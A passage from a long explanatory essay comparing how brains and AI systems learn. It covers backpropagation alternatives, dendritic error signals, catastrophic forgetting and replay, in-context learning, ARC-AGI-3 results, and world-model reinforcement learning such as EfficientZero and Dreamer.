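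Such circuits also have to wire themselves during development. *How artificial neural networks build their own learning machinery* (Michalowski, 2026) describes a network from MIT that starts with random connections and uses a few simple rules to organise both its processing and the machinery that corrects it. A genome could store such rules, so weight transport is no longer a strong reason to think that the brain cannot approximate backpropagation.

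### Targets and nudges

In target propagation, the feedback carries a desired activity instead of an error. The feedback connections learn to run the forward connections in reverse, to estimate which hidden activity would have produced the right output. For the bear, no single hidden activity can produce both 0 and 1, and the best compromise is 0.5. The hidden neuron's activity was 1, so its local error is −0.5. Changing the connections to reduce such errors generally isn't the same as following the gradient, but *Towards Scaling Difference Target Propagation by Learning Backprop Targets* (Ernoult, Normandin and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to train the feedback connections that makes the two similar.

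Equilibrium propagation works in networks whose connections run equally strongly in both directions. The network first settles into a stable state in response to the input. A weak force then pushes the outputs towards their targets, and the network settles again. Each connection changes according to the difference between the two states:

Δw<sub>ij</sub> = (η/β) × (x<sub>i</sub>x<sub>j</sub> after the push − x<sub>i</sub>x<sub>j</sub> before it)

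Here x<sub>i</sub> and x<sub>j</sub> are the activities of the two neurons that the connection joins, η is the learning rate and β is the strength of the push. In the limit as β approaches zero, the change equals the one gradient descent would make, even though each connection uses only the activity at its two ends. With a very weak push, however, noise easily hides the useful difference. *Holomorphic Equilibrium Propagation Computes Exact Gradients Through Finite Size Oscillations* (Laborieux and Zenke, 2022) presents a way to use larger pushes. *Toward Practical Equilibrium Propagation* (Liu and Chen, 2026) still describes existing versions as unstable and requiring extremely large amounts of computation, and proposes a new network design to address this.

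### Settling first, then changing the weights

Predictive coding gives each neuron a partner that measures its prediction error, the difference between the neuron's activity and what the previous layer predicted. During learning, the input and the correct outputs are held fixed while the neurons in between adjust to make the total squared error as small as possible. Half this total is called the energy. For a bear whose hidden neuron has activity h, it is

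E = ½(h − 1)<sup>2</sup> + ½(0 − h)<sup>2</sup> + ½(1 − h)<sup>2</sup>

The first term is the hidden neuron's error, and the other two are the errors for sound and smell. The energy is lowest when 3h = 2, so the hidden neuron settles at 0.67. The smell output, which had no error before, now has an error of 0.33, because the less active hidden neuron predicts too weak a salmon smell. The weights then change by the same local product as in step 3, which strengthens the connection from the hidden neuron to the smell output.

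The table compares the two methods. Predictive coding has a higher learning rate so that both methods reduce the expected sound by the same amount.

| | Backpropagation | Settling first |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden activity when the weights change | 1 | 0.67 |
| Error for sound | −1 | −0.67 |
| Error for smell | 0 | +0.33 |
| Expected sound next time | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Expected smell next time | 0.90 | 0.97 |

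In what Song and colleagues call prospective configuration, neurons first move towards the activity they should have after learning, and the weight changes then make that activity more likely. Earlier researchers saw the shift in activity as an unwanted side effect and suppressed it to get closer to backpropagation. If the weights change after only the first few steps of settling, predictive coding can give the same update as backpropagation.

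Prospective configuration reaches the same kind of solution in a different way. Millidge, Salvatori and colleagues proved in *A Theoretical Framework for Inference and Learning in Predictive Coding Networks* (2022) that it converges to points where the gradient of the ordinary loss is zero.

### Separate places for inputs and errors

A pyramidal neuron, the main type of cell in the cortex, receives input through branches called dendrites. The dendrites near the cell body mostly receive signals from earlier stages of processing, while a long dendrite that reaches towards the brain's surface receives feedback from later stages. If errors arrive in the long dendrite, the neuron could process its input and receive corrections at the same time. In *Dendritic Cortical Microcircuits Approximate the Backpropagation Algorithm* (2018), Sacramento, Costa and colleagues proposed that nearby inhibitory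 neurons learn to cancel the expected part of the feedback, leaving only the error in the long dendrite.

These proposals can be combined. *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* presents a model with adjustable feedback strength, which learns much as backpropagation does when feedback is weak and learns from targets when it is strong. *Teaching signal synchronization in deep neural networks with prospective neurons* (2025) offers a possible solution to the delay between activity and error. Its simulated neurons respond to where their input is heading, which keeps activity and error in step. Networks of these neurons learned as well as they would with instantaneous backpropagation.

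### How far the alternatives scale

The next table shows how each method relates to the gradient, where it has done about as well as backpropagation, and its drawbacks. CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten categories.

| Method | Relation to the true gradient | Where it has matched or nearly matched backpropagation | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback alignment, random feedback | Roughly the right direction once the weights align | Handwritten digits | Poor results on harder tasks |
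| The same, with learned feedback | Close | ImageNet (Akrout and colleagues) | A second learning process for the feedback |
| Target propagation | Different in general; similar with suitable feedback | CIFAR-10 (Ernoult and colleagues) | Training the reverse connections |
| Equilibrium propagation | Exact in the limit of a weak push | ImageNet at 32 by 32 pixels (Laborieux and Zenke) | Settling at least twice per update |
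| Predictive coding with full settling | Different at each step, but with the same stopping points | CIFAR-10, with better results than backpropagation (Song and colleagues) | Many settling steps per update |
| Dendritic compartments | Close when feedback is weak | Handwritten digits (Sacramento and colleagues) | More complicated neurons and local circuits |

Until recently, predictive coding had particular trouble training deep networks. In *μPC*, Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) trained networks of up to 128 layers by changing how the connection strengths scale with the network's size. The tasks were still simple image classification. None of the tests in the table comes close to the scale of pretraining a modern language model.

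*On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz, 2026) complicates the case for prospective configuration. It shows that even when a network settles fully, its weight changes approach those of backpropagation if it has far more neurons per layer than it has layers. The proof covers linear networks, and experiments with other designs, including transformers, found close agreement.

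The bear's network shows why if we replace its single hidden neuron with 100 identical ones, each with a connection of 0.01 to each output. Each neuron can then do very little to reduce the errors, so its activity settles at 0.99 instead of 0.67. The smell error falls from 0.33 to 0.01, and the extra correction to the smell connections almost disappears. Innocenti and colleagues point out that the brain is also much wider than it is deep. If its connections scale in the way the result requires, predictive coding would explain how the brain approximates backpropagation, but not how it improves on it.

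### Looking for error signals in the cortex

Until recently, the evidence for error signals in the cortex was indirect. *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream* found that activity in the visual cortex fits models whose neurons represent errors as well as features of the image. But such activity could help with perception without changing any synapses. Researchers also couldn't tell what error a given neuron should receive, because they didn't know how that neuron affected an animal's performance.

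Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, solved this problem by choosing what effect each neuron would have. They connected two groups of four or five neurons in a mouse's cortex to a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in one group turned the pattern towards a target angle, and activity in the other turned it away. The mouse got sugar water if the pattern reached the target within 28 seconds. The researchers therefore knew which neurons should become more active and which less.

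The researchers measured activity near each cell body and in its distant dendrite, then checked whether the dendrite's signal was stronger or weaker than the cell body's activity would predict. In all six mice, dendrites in the helpful group had relatively strong signals when the pattern was getting closer to the target, and those in the unhelpful group had relatively strong signals when it was moving away. A single broadcast error would have affected both groups in the same way. When the researchers activated inhibitory cells that act on these dendrites, the difference between the groups disappeared and the mice did not learn properly.

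The paper appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. In the McGovern Institute's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn*, senior author Mark Harnett called it the first biological evidence of learning from neuron-specific signals in the cortex. The study is strong evidence against the view that the cortex has only broadcast feedback, but weaker evidence for backpropagation, because the signals followed how quickly the error was changing rather than the error itself. Francioni and colleagues say the results could also fit target propagation. They recorded from one area, so they could not see whether errors pass backward between stages of processing. The inhibition may also have disrupted the dendrites' other functions.

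A second study, *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata* (Scheib, Newman and colleagues, 2026), found dendritic signals that depended on how the animal responded to its error. The researchers trained mice to lick one of two spouts after a sound, then moved both spouts. The mice often aimed at the correct spout but hit the other one. In 54% of these cases, they tried again for the correct spout. The distant dendrites were especially active when the mice tried again, but not when they gave up, although the initial error was the same. The activity peaked about 200 milliseconds after the second lick touched the spout, which was too late to have caused that lick. It could have helped the mouse learn from the correction, but the researchers did not test this by blocking the activity.

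Evidence from people has been less encouraging for backpropagation. *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* describes a search for correction signals moving backward through the human visual cortex in the order that backpropagation predicts, but the brain responses did not match that order.

### Whether the brain's rule is better

The mouse recordings do not show whether the brain's rule is better than backpropagation. Marblestone told Patel that the brain might use "crappy versions of backprop" to learn through a few layers. *Brains and backprop* says that evolution might have been unable to find backpropagation at all. If so, the brain's use of another rule would not be evidence about which rule is better.

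Song and colleagues offer the most direct evidence that the brain's rule could be better. A predictive coding network and an ordinary network with the same weights make the same predictions, so the researchers could change only the learning rule. They tuned the learning rate separately for each rule. In a 15-layer network, error fell faster with prospective configuration, and its advantage grew with depth. It also did better when training examples were scarce and when the meanings of the outputs kept changing. In one test, networks alternated between two sets of clothing categories, and those using prospective configuration forgot less of the first set while learning the second.

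The advantage was larger when the network updated its weights after every example, as an animal has to. Backpropagation relies on averaging over a batch of examples to smooth out erratic changes. Engineers can easily provide batches, so part of the benefit comes from solving a problem that AI training doesn't have. The experiments used small image tasks and did not show the data savings of a thousandfold or more needed to match people's data efficiency.

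Song and colleagues also argue that prospective configuration explains human behaviour better than backpropagation does. In one experiment, people moved a stick towards a target while a force pushed it off course, in one direction when the background was blue and in the other when it was red. Later, they briefly felt the "blue" force while the background was red. This changed how they moved the next time the background was blue. In the researchers' small network, backpropagation could not produce this effect because the hidden neuron for the blue context was inactive. With prospective configuration, the force activated that neuron before the weights changed.

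That is good evidence that people infer a hidden context before they learn, but it doesn't show that their synapses follow this particular rule. Bayesian models had already explained the same behaviour. A larger network trained by backpropagation could also infer the context in its activity, much as a language model does during in-context learning.

### Hinton's argument for backpropagation

Hinton, who helped popularise backpropagation in the 1980s, has suggested that it may be a better learning algorithm than the brain's. In 2023 he told MIT Technology Review that the brain has about 100 trillion connections and large language models had at most a trillion, yet GPT-4 contained hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. Frontier models have grown since then, but they still have far fewer connections than the brain.

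The argument is persuasive about how much knowledge backpropagation can store in each connection, but sample efficiency concerns how much a learner gets from each example. *Human Brain Vs. Computer Brain* points out that people live for only about a billion seconds and have to learn from much less data. With 100 trillion connections, a person has about 100,000 for every second of life.

A brain with many synapses and little experience would store little per synapse even if its learning rule were perfect. If someone remembered all 200 million words they had met by adulthood, at 16 bits a word, they would store 3.2 billion bits, or one bit for every 30,000 synapses. People also learn from sight and touch, but the calculation shows that a low average can result from limited experience as well as from a poor learning rule. Even if Hinton is right that backpropagation stores knowledge more compactly,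 the brain could still learn more from each experience.

### Rules for wet hardware

Some features of biological learning may only be adaptations to living tissue. A synapse has direct access to little beyond the activity of the two cells it joins and the chemicals around it. Signals travel slowly, and long connections take up space and energy. Local rules suit these conditions, but a digital chip can store activity exactly and reuse the forward weights in the backward pass. It can compute the exact gradient with about twice the computation of the forward pass, while a rule that needs dozens of settling steps takes far more. Mihai Petrovici, who leads the Bern group, says the group's goal "is not to replace backpropagation on conventional computers".

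Different hardware could change how predictive coding compares with backpropagation. Backpropagation has to work through the layers in order, while in predictive coding all the layers can adjust at once. Song and colleagues note that an analogue device could settle physically instead of simulating each step, possibly making predictive coding networks faster than backpropagation. This would save time and energy but would not reduce the amount of data needed.

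Other features of biological learning are adapted more to how an animal lives than to its tissue. An animal meets events one at a time, cannot shuffle them into batches, and has to act sensibly while it learns. A rule suited to those conditions could also be useful in software, especially in models that must keep learning after release. Even a rule that needed more computation might be worthwhile if companies had more computing power than good data. The best test would be to repeat Song and colleagues' comparison at much larger scales, with equally strong priors and carefully tuned backpropagation. If the data savings grew with scale, the rule could explain much of the human advantage, whereas a small, constant saving would mean that most of the advantage had other causes.

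The brain may also have more than one rule. Quanta Magazine's *A New Type of Neuroplasticity Rewires the Brain After a Single Experience* (2026) describes how a single experience can change synapses in the hippocampus. A slow, error-driven rule in the cortex therefore need not explain everything people learn quickly.

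## Rapid memory and learning without forgetting

A learner that stores new experiences quickly must also avoid damaging what it already knows. When a neural network trains on one task and then on another, it often loses much of its ability on the first. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because both tasks use the same weights.

Forgetting can occur in a network with only two weights. Suppose the network predicts whether a seven will win a round of cards. One input is 1 when the card is a seven, the other is 1 when the players have agreed that sevens beat everything, and the prediction is the sum of the weights on the active inputs. Both weights start at 0. The network first trains on the game where sevens beat everything. Both inputs are active and the right answer is 1, so gradient descent raises each weight to 0.5. Training then continues on ordinary whist, where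 a seven usually loses. Only the first input is active and the right answer is 0, so the first weight falls to 0. When the players return to the first game, the network predicts 0.5, which is no better than chance.

The network could handle both games, since weights of 0 and 1 give the right answer in each. Training reaches those weights if the two games keep alternating, because each return to the new game halves the error left after training on whist.

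McCloskey and Cohen (1989), in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, found the same problem in a larger network that learned addition. They taught it 17 sums that included a 1, then 17 that included a 2. Children can normally learn to add 2 without forgetting how to add 1, but within a few rounds of practice on the new sums, the network's score on the old ones fell from 100% to about 20%. After 15 rounds, it got none of the old sums right.

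Loss of plasticity is a different failure, in which a network gradually becomes worse at learning anything new. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a network to tell apart two kinds of photograph, such as two species of animal, from 1,200 examples, then trained the same network on thousands of new pairs, one after another. They tested only the current pair, so forgetting earlier pairs could not lower the score. Accuracy still fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a network without hidden layers. The network kept learning when they continually replaced a tiny fraction of its least useful units with new, randomly connected ones.

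### A fast store and a slow one

Engineers can usually keep a model from forgetting by shuffling all its data together before training. Animals can't do this, but their brains may do something similar. In 1995, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed the theory of complementary learning systems. In this theory, the hippocampus records individual events quickly, while the cortex changes slowly, so it picks up what many events have in common. Between events, the hippocampus reactivates its records, which lets the cortex learn new material mixed with old.

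They illustrated the need to mix new examples with old ones using a network trained on facts about birds and fish. A penguin doesn't fit the usual pattern, because it is a bird that swims and can't fly. When trained on the penguin alone, the network learned about it quickly but lost some of what it had learned about other animals. Mixing the penguin in with the old examples took longer but did little damage.

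The patient Henry Molaison provided some of the best-known evidence for separate memory stores. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus on both sides of his brain to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could hardly form any new memories of events, but he kept many from his early life. He could still improve at tasks such as tracing a shape seen in a mirror, although he did not remember practising.

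Researchers have since recorded this reactivation. Wilson and McNaughton (1994) found that hippocampal cells that had fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again while it slept. Later recordings showed cells firing in the same order as they had along a whole route, but in a fraction of the time the rat took to run it. Girardeau and colleagues (2009) used brain stimulation to interrupt the bursts of activity in which this replay occurs. Their rats learned a maze more slowly than rats that received the same stimulation at other moments. The bursts therefore seem to matter for memory, though the stimulation may have disrupted more than replay.

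Replay makes it harder to compare how much data brains and networks use. A child may hear a sentence only once, but replay may give the child's cortex several chances to learn from it. Replay works more like extra passes through a training set than like extra data, because it adds no new information about the world.

The slow store can also work quickly. Tse and colleagues (2007) spent weeks teaching rats which flavour of food was buried at which spot in an arena. The rats could then learn two new flavours and places in a single trial, and still remembered them after the researchers destroyed the hippocampus two days later. Quick consolidation apparently depended on a framework the rats already had. The speed seems to come from prior knowledge as much as from a special memory system.

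### One event and one place cell

The best-understood mechanism for learning from a single experience is behavioural-timescale plasticity, which Bittner, Milstein and colleagues (2017) studied in mice running on a treadmill. Sometimes a hippocampal cell produces a plateau potential, an unusually long electrical event in its dendrites. Synapses that were active within a few seconds before or after the plateau then become much stronger, even if the cell was silent when they were active. Artificially triggering a single plateau at one spot on the treadmill could make the cell a place cell for that spot.

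The timing rule described earlier, by contrast, links spikes only tens of milliseconds apart and typically needs many repetitions. A window of several seconds covers a stretch of the mouse's run. On later laps the cell starts firing before the mouse reaches the spot, so a single event has stored something like a prediction.

Such a large change would risk damaging other lessons in the two-weight network, where every lesson uses a shared weight. The hippocampus can tolerate it partly because few of its cells are active at any moment, so two memories overlap less. A computer can also easily store something in one step. It is harder to choose what to store and to add it to a shared set of weights without damaging what they already store.

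### Four engineering answers

Replay was also an early answer to forgetting in AI. DeepMind's 2015 Atari-playing program stored its most recent million moments of play and trained on random samples of them. Language models need surprisingly little replay. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) continued pretraining models on a new collection of English text, with 5% of the old collection mixed in. With suitable learning rates, models of up to 10 billion parameters did about as well as models retrained from scratch on both collections. Developers can therefore limit forgetting if they still have the old data.

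Another approach protects the weights that mattered most for the old task. Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017, adds a penalty to the new task's loss:

L = L<sub>new</sub> + (λ/2) Σ F<sub>i</sub>(θ<sub>i</sub> − θ<sub>i,old</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

Here F<sub>i</sub> estimates how much the old task depends on weight i, and λ sets the strength of the protection. In the card network, both weights mattered equally for the new game. With λ = 1 and half the squared error as the loss, training on whist lowers the first weight only to 0.25. The network then predicts 0.75 in the new game and 0.25 in whist, which is a fair compromise. But it never finds the perfect weights of 0 and 1, because the penalty treats each weight separately and doesn't account for how raising one could make up for lowering the other.

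*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) generalises the idea of fast and slow stores by describing a network as a set of learning processes that update at different speeds. In the tested design, some blocks of weights change after short stretches of text and others only after long ones, so a passing detail can alter the fast blocks without disturbing the slow ones. Models of this design with up to 1.3 billion parameters predicted text better than ordinary transformers of the same size. It is unknown whether this holds at frontier scale.

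Test-time training changes a model's weights while the model is in use. In the version by Tandon and colleagues (2025), a model reads a chunk of a long document, measures how badly it predicted the chunk, and takes a gradient step on some of its weights before reading on. An outer training loop, run beforehand, sets the starting weights so that these steps work well. Models of 3 billion parameters benefited from longer documents as much as models that could attend to every earlier word, and they ran 2.7 times faster on 128,000 tokens. They were much worse at retrieving an exact detail from much earlier in the document. The updates last for only one document, so the method is a different kind of short-term memory.

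Deployed models in late 2026 still normally run with fixed weights. They carry information between sessions only as text, in notes, files and summaries that software puts back into the input. Their weights don't change until the developer's next training run.

### In-context learning as working memory

A model that can learn a new task from its input may not need a hippocampus to learn quickly. *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025) compares in-context learning to working memory, which holds information in ongoing neural activity. It compares in-weight learning to changes in synapses. A beginner at chess can infer how the knight moves from a few examples, but needs years to develop a feel for complicated positions.

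One test builds on an earlier experiment in which people learned where coloured animals belonged on a five-by-five grid. Colour determined one coordinate and species the other. People saw nine of the 25 combinations and had to work out the remaining 16. When the examples came in related blocks, 47 of 58 people managed it, compared with 36 of 60 when the order was random.

A transformer that started from random weights could learn the nine examples if they came in random order, but it could not solve the other 16. When the examples came in blocks, it forgot the earlier ones. The researchers then trained transformers on many tasks of this kind. These networks could solve a new task in context almost perfectly, and like people, they did better with blocks. This advantage came from the training tasks, which the researchers had also arranged in blocks. More tellingly, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also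 did better with blocks, without any such training.

The comparison also predicts that a network will retain less of a task it solves in context, because it makes few errors and so its weights change little. Russin and colleagues tested this by randomly blocking a network's access to some of the examples in its input. The network learned more slowly but afterwards remembered more without the examples. People similarly learn more slowly but retain more later when they have more items to keep in mind.

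The analogy with working memory leaves out the hippocampus, which can store the memory of a single event for days without continuous neural activity. A model's input falls somewhere between the two. It holds far more than human working memory and keeps it exactly, but only until the session ends.

### People and reasoning models on the same games

In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared fast learning in people and machines. They used recordings of 32 adults who had each learned six simple nine-level video games in a brain scanner. Coloured squares stood for the objects, and players had to discover the rules by playing. The researchers gave the same games to eight reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The models played with fixed weights. They received each scene as text, along with a general description of such games and hints about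 looking for rules.

The main measure was how many steps a player took to first win a level. The researchers calculated how far each program's distribution of step counts was from people's, on a logarithmic scale where 0 is a perfect match.

| Player | Distance from people | Levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.28 | At most 55% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Below 0.49 | 11% |
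| EMPA | 0.49 | 64% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.65 | 59% |
| Double DQN (deep reinforcement learning) | 3.07 | 28% |

The reasoning models needed far less experience than the deep reinforcement learning program, which had to change its weights to learn each level. Unlike EMPA, they had no built-in language for describing games. But the small Qwen model came closer to people's times than EMPA did while solving only 11% of the levels. Time to a first win leaves out levels that a player never wins, so a program that wins only easy levels can score misleadingly well. The results suggest that these models learned at about human speed on the levels they learned, but failed more often than people did.

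The models also made less use of a previous win than people did. People typically took 32 steps to win a level again, while the models' medians ranged from 45 to 88. Some models repeated their first winning route, including its detours, even when their written reasoning had mentioned a shorter one. Larger Qwen models did this less, and DeepSeek's models almost never did.

The brain scans provide limited evidence about learning. Botos and colleagues fed the models scenes from people's games and used the models' internal activity to predict brain activity. In visual areas, the best correlations were about 0.07 to 0.10, compared with less than 0.015 for the reinforcement learning programs. However, they cleared the models' context between moments, so the activity reflected the current scene, not anything learned during the game. They therefore interpret the match as a similarity in how people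 and models represent a scene, which leaves open whether the two learn in the same way.

### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark measures how quickly a player learns an unfamiliar game, and includes a human baseline. Each game has several levels played on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. There are no instructions, so the player has to discover both the goal and the rules. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and relied only on core knowledge such as objects and simple physics (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*).

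The score depends on action efficiency. Only moves in the game count as actions, and a model can reason for as long as it likes between them. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a, the model scores

S = min(1.15, (h/a)<sup>2</sup>)

This is the version of the formula in *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scoring program. The benchmark's own paper puts the cap inside the square, which would allow 132% on a level, although its text gives a maximum of 115%. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, unfinished levels score zero, and a game's total can't exceed 100%.

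The baseline is quite demanding. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation set the baseline at roughly the median number of actions among those who finished the level. The foundation required only two of the ten to complete the whole game, so an average person would score below 100%.

In March 2026 the best model scored 0.5%. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reports a best verified score of 7.8% by July. The later figures in the table come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

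| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the developer's models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | – |

If GPT-6.2 Astra had finished every level at the same relative pace, its score of 70.3% would mean it took about 19% more actions than the baseline. Its predecessor had already used fewer actions than the median person tested on 96% of levels. So a frontier model can now learn an unfamiliar game in as few actions as a person, without changing its weights. This is strong evidence against the claim that AI lacks any counterpart to fast human learning.

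We can learn less from the result about how the model became so quick. These models had already been trained on trillions of tokens, and they may also have practised on similar games. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, warns that a developer could generate lookalike games in bulk, and it suspects that something similar happened with the benchmark's two predecessors. It made the private games differ from the public ones to limit the benefit of such practice. The test also allows expensive thinking, and at ARC Prize's prices, GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $340 for each of the 55 games.

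The earlier models faced other obstacles besides rule learning. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated the logic of five public games as closely as possible in short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level in the text versions, though it had scored 0.4% on the official test, which suggests that much of its trouble was in making sense of the grids.

### When the context ends

The usual objection to calling in-context learning real learning is that what the model learns is lost with the context. Results from the two ARC-AGI-3 setups suggest how much this loss matters. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted one also preserves its internal reasoning state between moves and condenses long histories. At "high" reasoning effort in both, GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8% with the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapted one. The weights were identical, so most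 of the gap probably came from information missing from the notes.

Better notes can make up for much of what a model forgets. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces an example in which the model tracks the state of a puzzle in a terse private shorthand. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that saves confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files, which remain available when the context fills up. The system ran an open model on a single graphics processor and scored 75.6% on the competition's public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games.

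A file can preserve a rule indefinitely, and people depend on written records too, but some skills are hard to write down. In another test by Russin and colleagues, networks sorted lines into two categories. They learned well in context when length alone decided the category, but struggled when it depended on length and angle together, and then needed changes to their weights. A radiologist's ability to spot a faint shadow is probably more like the harder task, and written notes would not be enough to teach it.

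The length of a model's input is also a limit. At Patel's estimate of 2,000 words an hour, a person takes in about 45,000 tokens of language a day. The largest input that the K2 Team used in training, 512,000 tokens, would hold about 11 days of that, while an employee draws on years of it.

Moving lessons from the context into the weights would solve both problems, but ordinary fine-tuning does this badly. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared giving models facts in context with fine-tuning them on the same facts. With the facts in context, models often drew conclusions that they missed after fine-tuning, such as the reverse of a stated relation. Fine-tuning worked better when the researchers first had a model work out the facts' implications in context and added these to the training data.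 The procedure resembles replay, in that the fast system (the context) produces training data for the slow one (the weights).

No widely used model updates its own weights each day with what it learned from its work. This is weak evidence that the methods don't exist, because companies have other reasons to avoid such updates. Millions of users share a single set of weights, so one customer's private information or an attacker's false claims could reach all of them.

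## World models, planning and choosing what to learn from

Replay lets a learner study the same event more than once. A world model predicts what will happen next, including the results of the learner's own actions, so the learner can also study events that never happened. A child who has seen one glass fall off a table and break can imagine a cup doing the same, and learn to move cups away from the edge without breaking any.

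In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the brain holds a small-scale model of reality and uses it to try out actions, according to *世界模型* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 科技日报 (Science and Technology Daily). In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber built a neural network that could practise a video game inside a simulation it had learned. Model-based reinforcement learning is any method in which a program learns to act partly by planning or practising inside such a model.

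### One turn of the loop

Dreamer, a family of game-playing and robot-control programs, repeats four steps:

1. Learn to predict. The program plays for a while and stores what it saw, what it did and what reward it got. From these records, the world model learns to compress each image into a short list of numbers. It also learns to predict the next list, the reward, and whether the game will continue.
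2. Imagine. Starting from a stored moment, the policy (the part of the program that picks actions) chooses an action. The world model predicts the result, the policy responds to the prediction, and so on for a set number of steps.
3. Update the policy. The program scores the imagined sequences and makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected.
4. Act again. The new policy plays the real game and reaches situations that the old one never met. The new records then correct the world model.

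*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the score for each imagined step as

R<sub>t</sub> = r<sub>t</sub> + γ[(1 − λ)V(s<sub>t+1</sub>) + λR<sub>t+1</sub>]

Here r is the predicted reward, V is the estimated value of the next situation, and γ discounts later rewards. λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight to give rewards imagined further ahead. When λ is 0, the formula is the target that temporal-difference learning uses.

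When the mouse was learning to expect water after an odour, the odour still had a value of zero after one trial. A mouse with a world model could learn from that trial that a wait follows the odour and water follows the wait, then imagine nine more trials instead of experiencing them. This would raise the odour's value to 0.89, close to its final value of 0.9. But if water really comes only half the time, the correct value is 0.45, and the imagined trials would only make the mouse more confident in a wrong estimate.

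### Two hours of Atari

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that also uses its world model to plan each move. The program samples several possible actions, then repeatedly predicts where each might lead and discards the weaker half until one is left. The policy then learns to imitate the outcome of the search, so the next search starts from better guesses. The program also re-evaluates old records with its current model. Early in training, when the model is least accurate, the program relies more on the rewards it received.

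The Atari 100k benchmark allows a program 100,000 actions, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 games. A score of 0 means random play and 1 means human performance. According to *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026), the human players had the same limit on practice, so the scores compare fairly directly how much play each learner needs. Wang and colleagues report a mean score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29. Their scores for individual games vary enormously and give a slightly different mean and median, 2.68 and 1.23.

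| Game | Random play | Human | EfficientZero V2 | Relative to human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400.1 | 1,383% |
| Asterix | 210 | 8,503 | 61,810 | 743% |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.8 | 118% |
| Ms Pacman | 307 | 6,952 | 2,251 | 29% |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 | 5% |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 | 0.1% |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 0 | 0% |

The program beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games. Two of them, Breakout and Demon Attack, account for more than a third of the mean.

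In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only on reaching the other side, which almost never happens with random play. A world model can't help much, because it can't predict a reward unlike any it has encountered. A person who sees a chicken beside a road can guess the aim immediately. Curiosity rewards can help a program find its first points, but the person's advantage in such games comes mostly from prior knowledge.

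It is less clear how much of the program's success came from imagining. BBF, a program that does no planning, had a mean of 2.25 and a median of 0.92 in the same comparison. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, improved BBF by averaging the value estimates of five networks. This raised their main measure, the average of the middle half of the scores, from 0.84 to 0.96, using about eight times as much computation. A few easy games can't inflate that measure. A similar calculation from EfficientZero V2's game scores gives about 1.3, so it is still ahead, but not by a large factor.

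BBF does learn to predict its own future internal states, but it doesn't use those predictions to plan. Prediction may therefore help partly by teaching a network useful ways to represent the game. An experiment in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) supports this. It stopped either reward information or image prediction from shaping the internal representations of DreamerV3, the third Dreamer, and showed that DreamerV3 depended mostly on image prediction.

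A program can play well even with a weak world model. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) tests this by freezing a trained program's world model and training a new policy entirely inside it. A weak model may be good enough for the original program because continued play corrects it in the situations that matter.

### Minecraft without playing Minecraft

Dreamer 4 learned without that correction. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) gave it 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play by paid players, including their mouse and keyboard actions. It first learned to predict the video, then to imitate the players on 20 tasks and predict rewards. Finally, it improved its policy in imagined play generated by its world model, with a penalty for straying too far from the players' behavior. It did not act in the real game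 until the researchers tested it.

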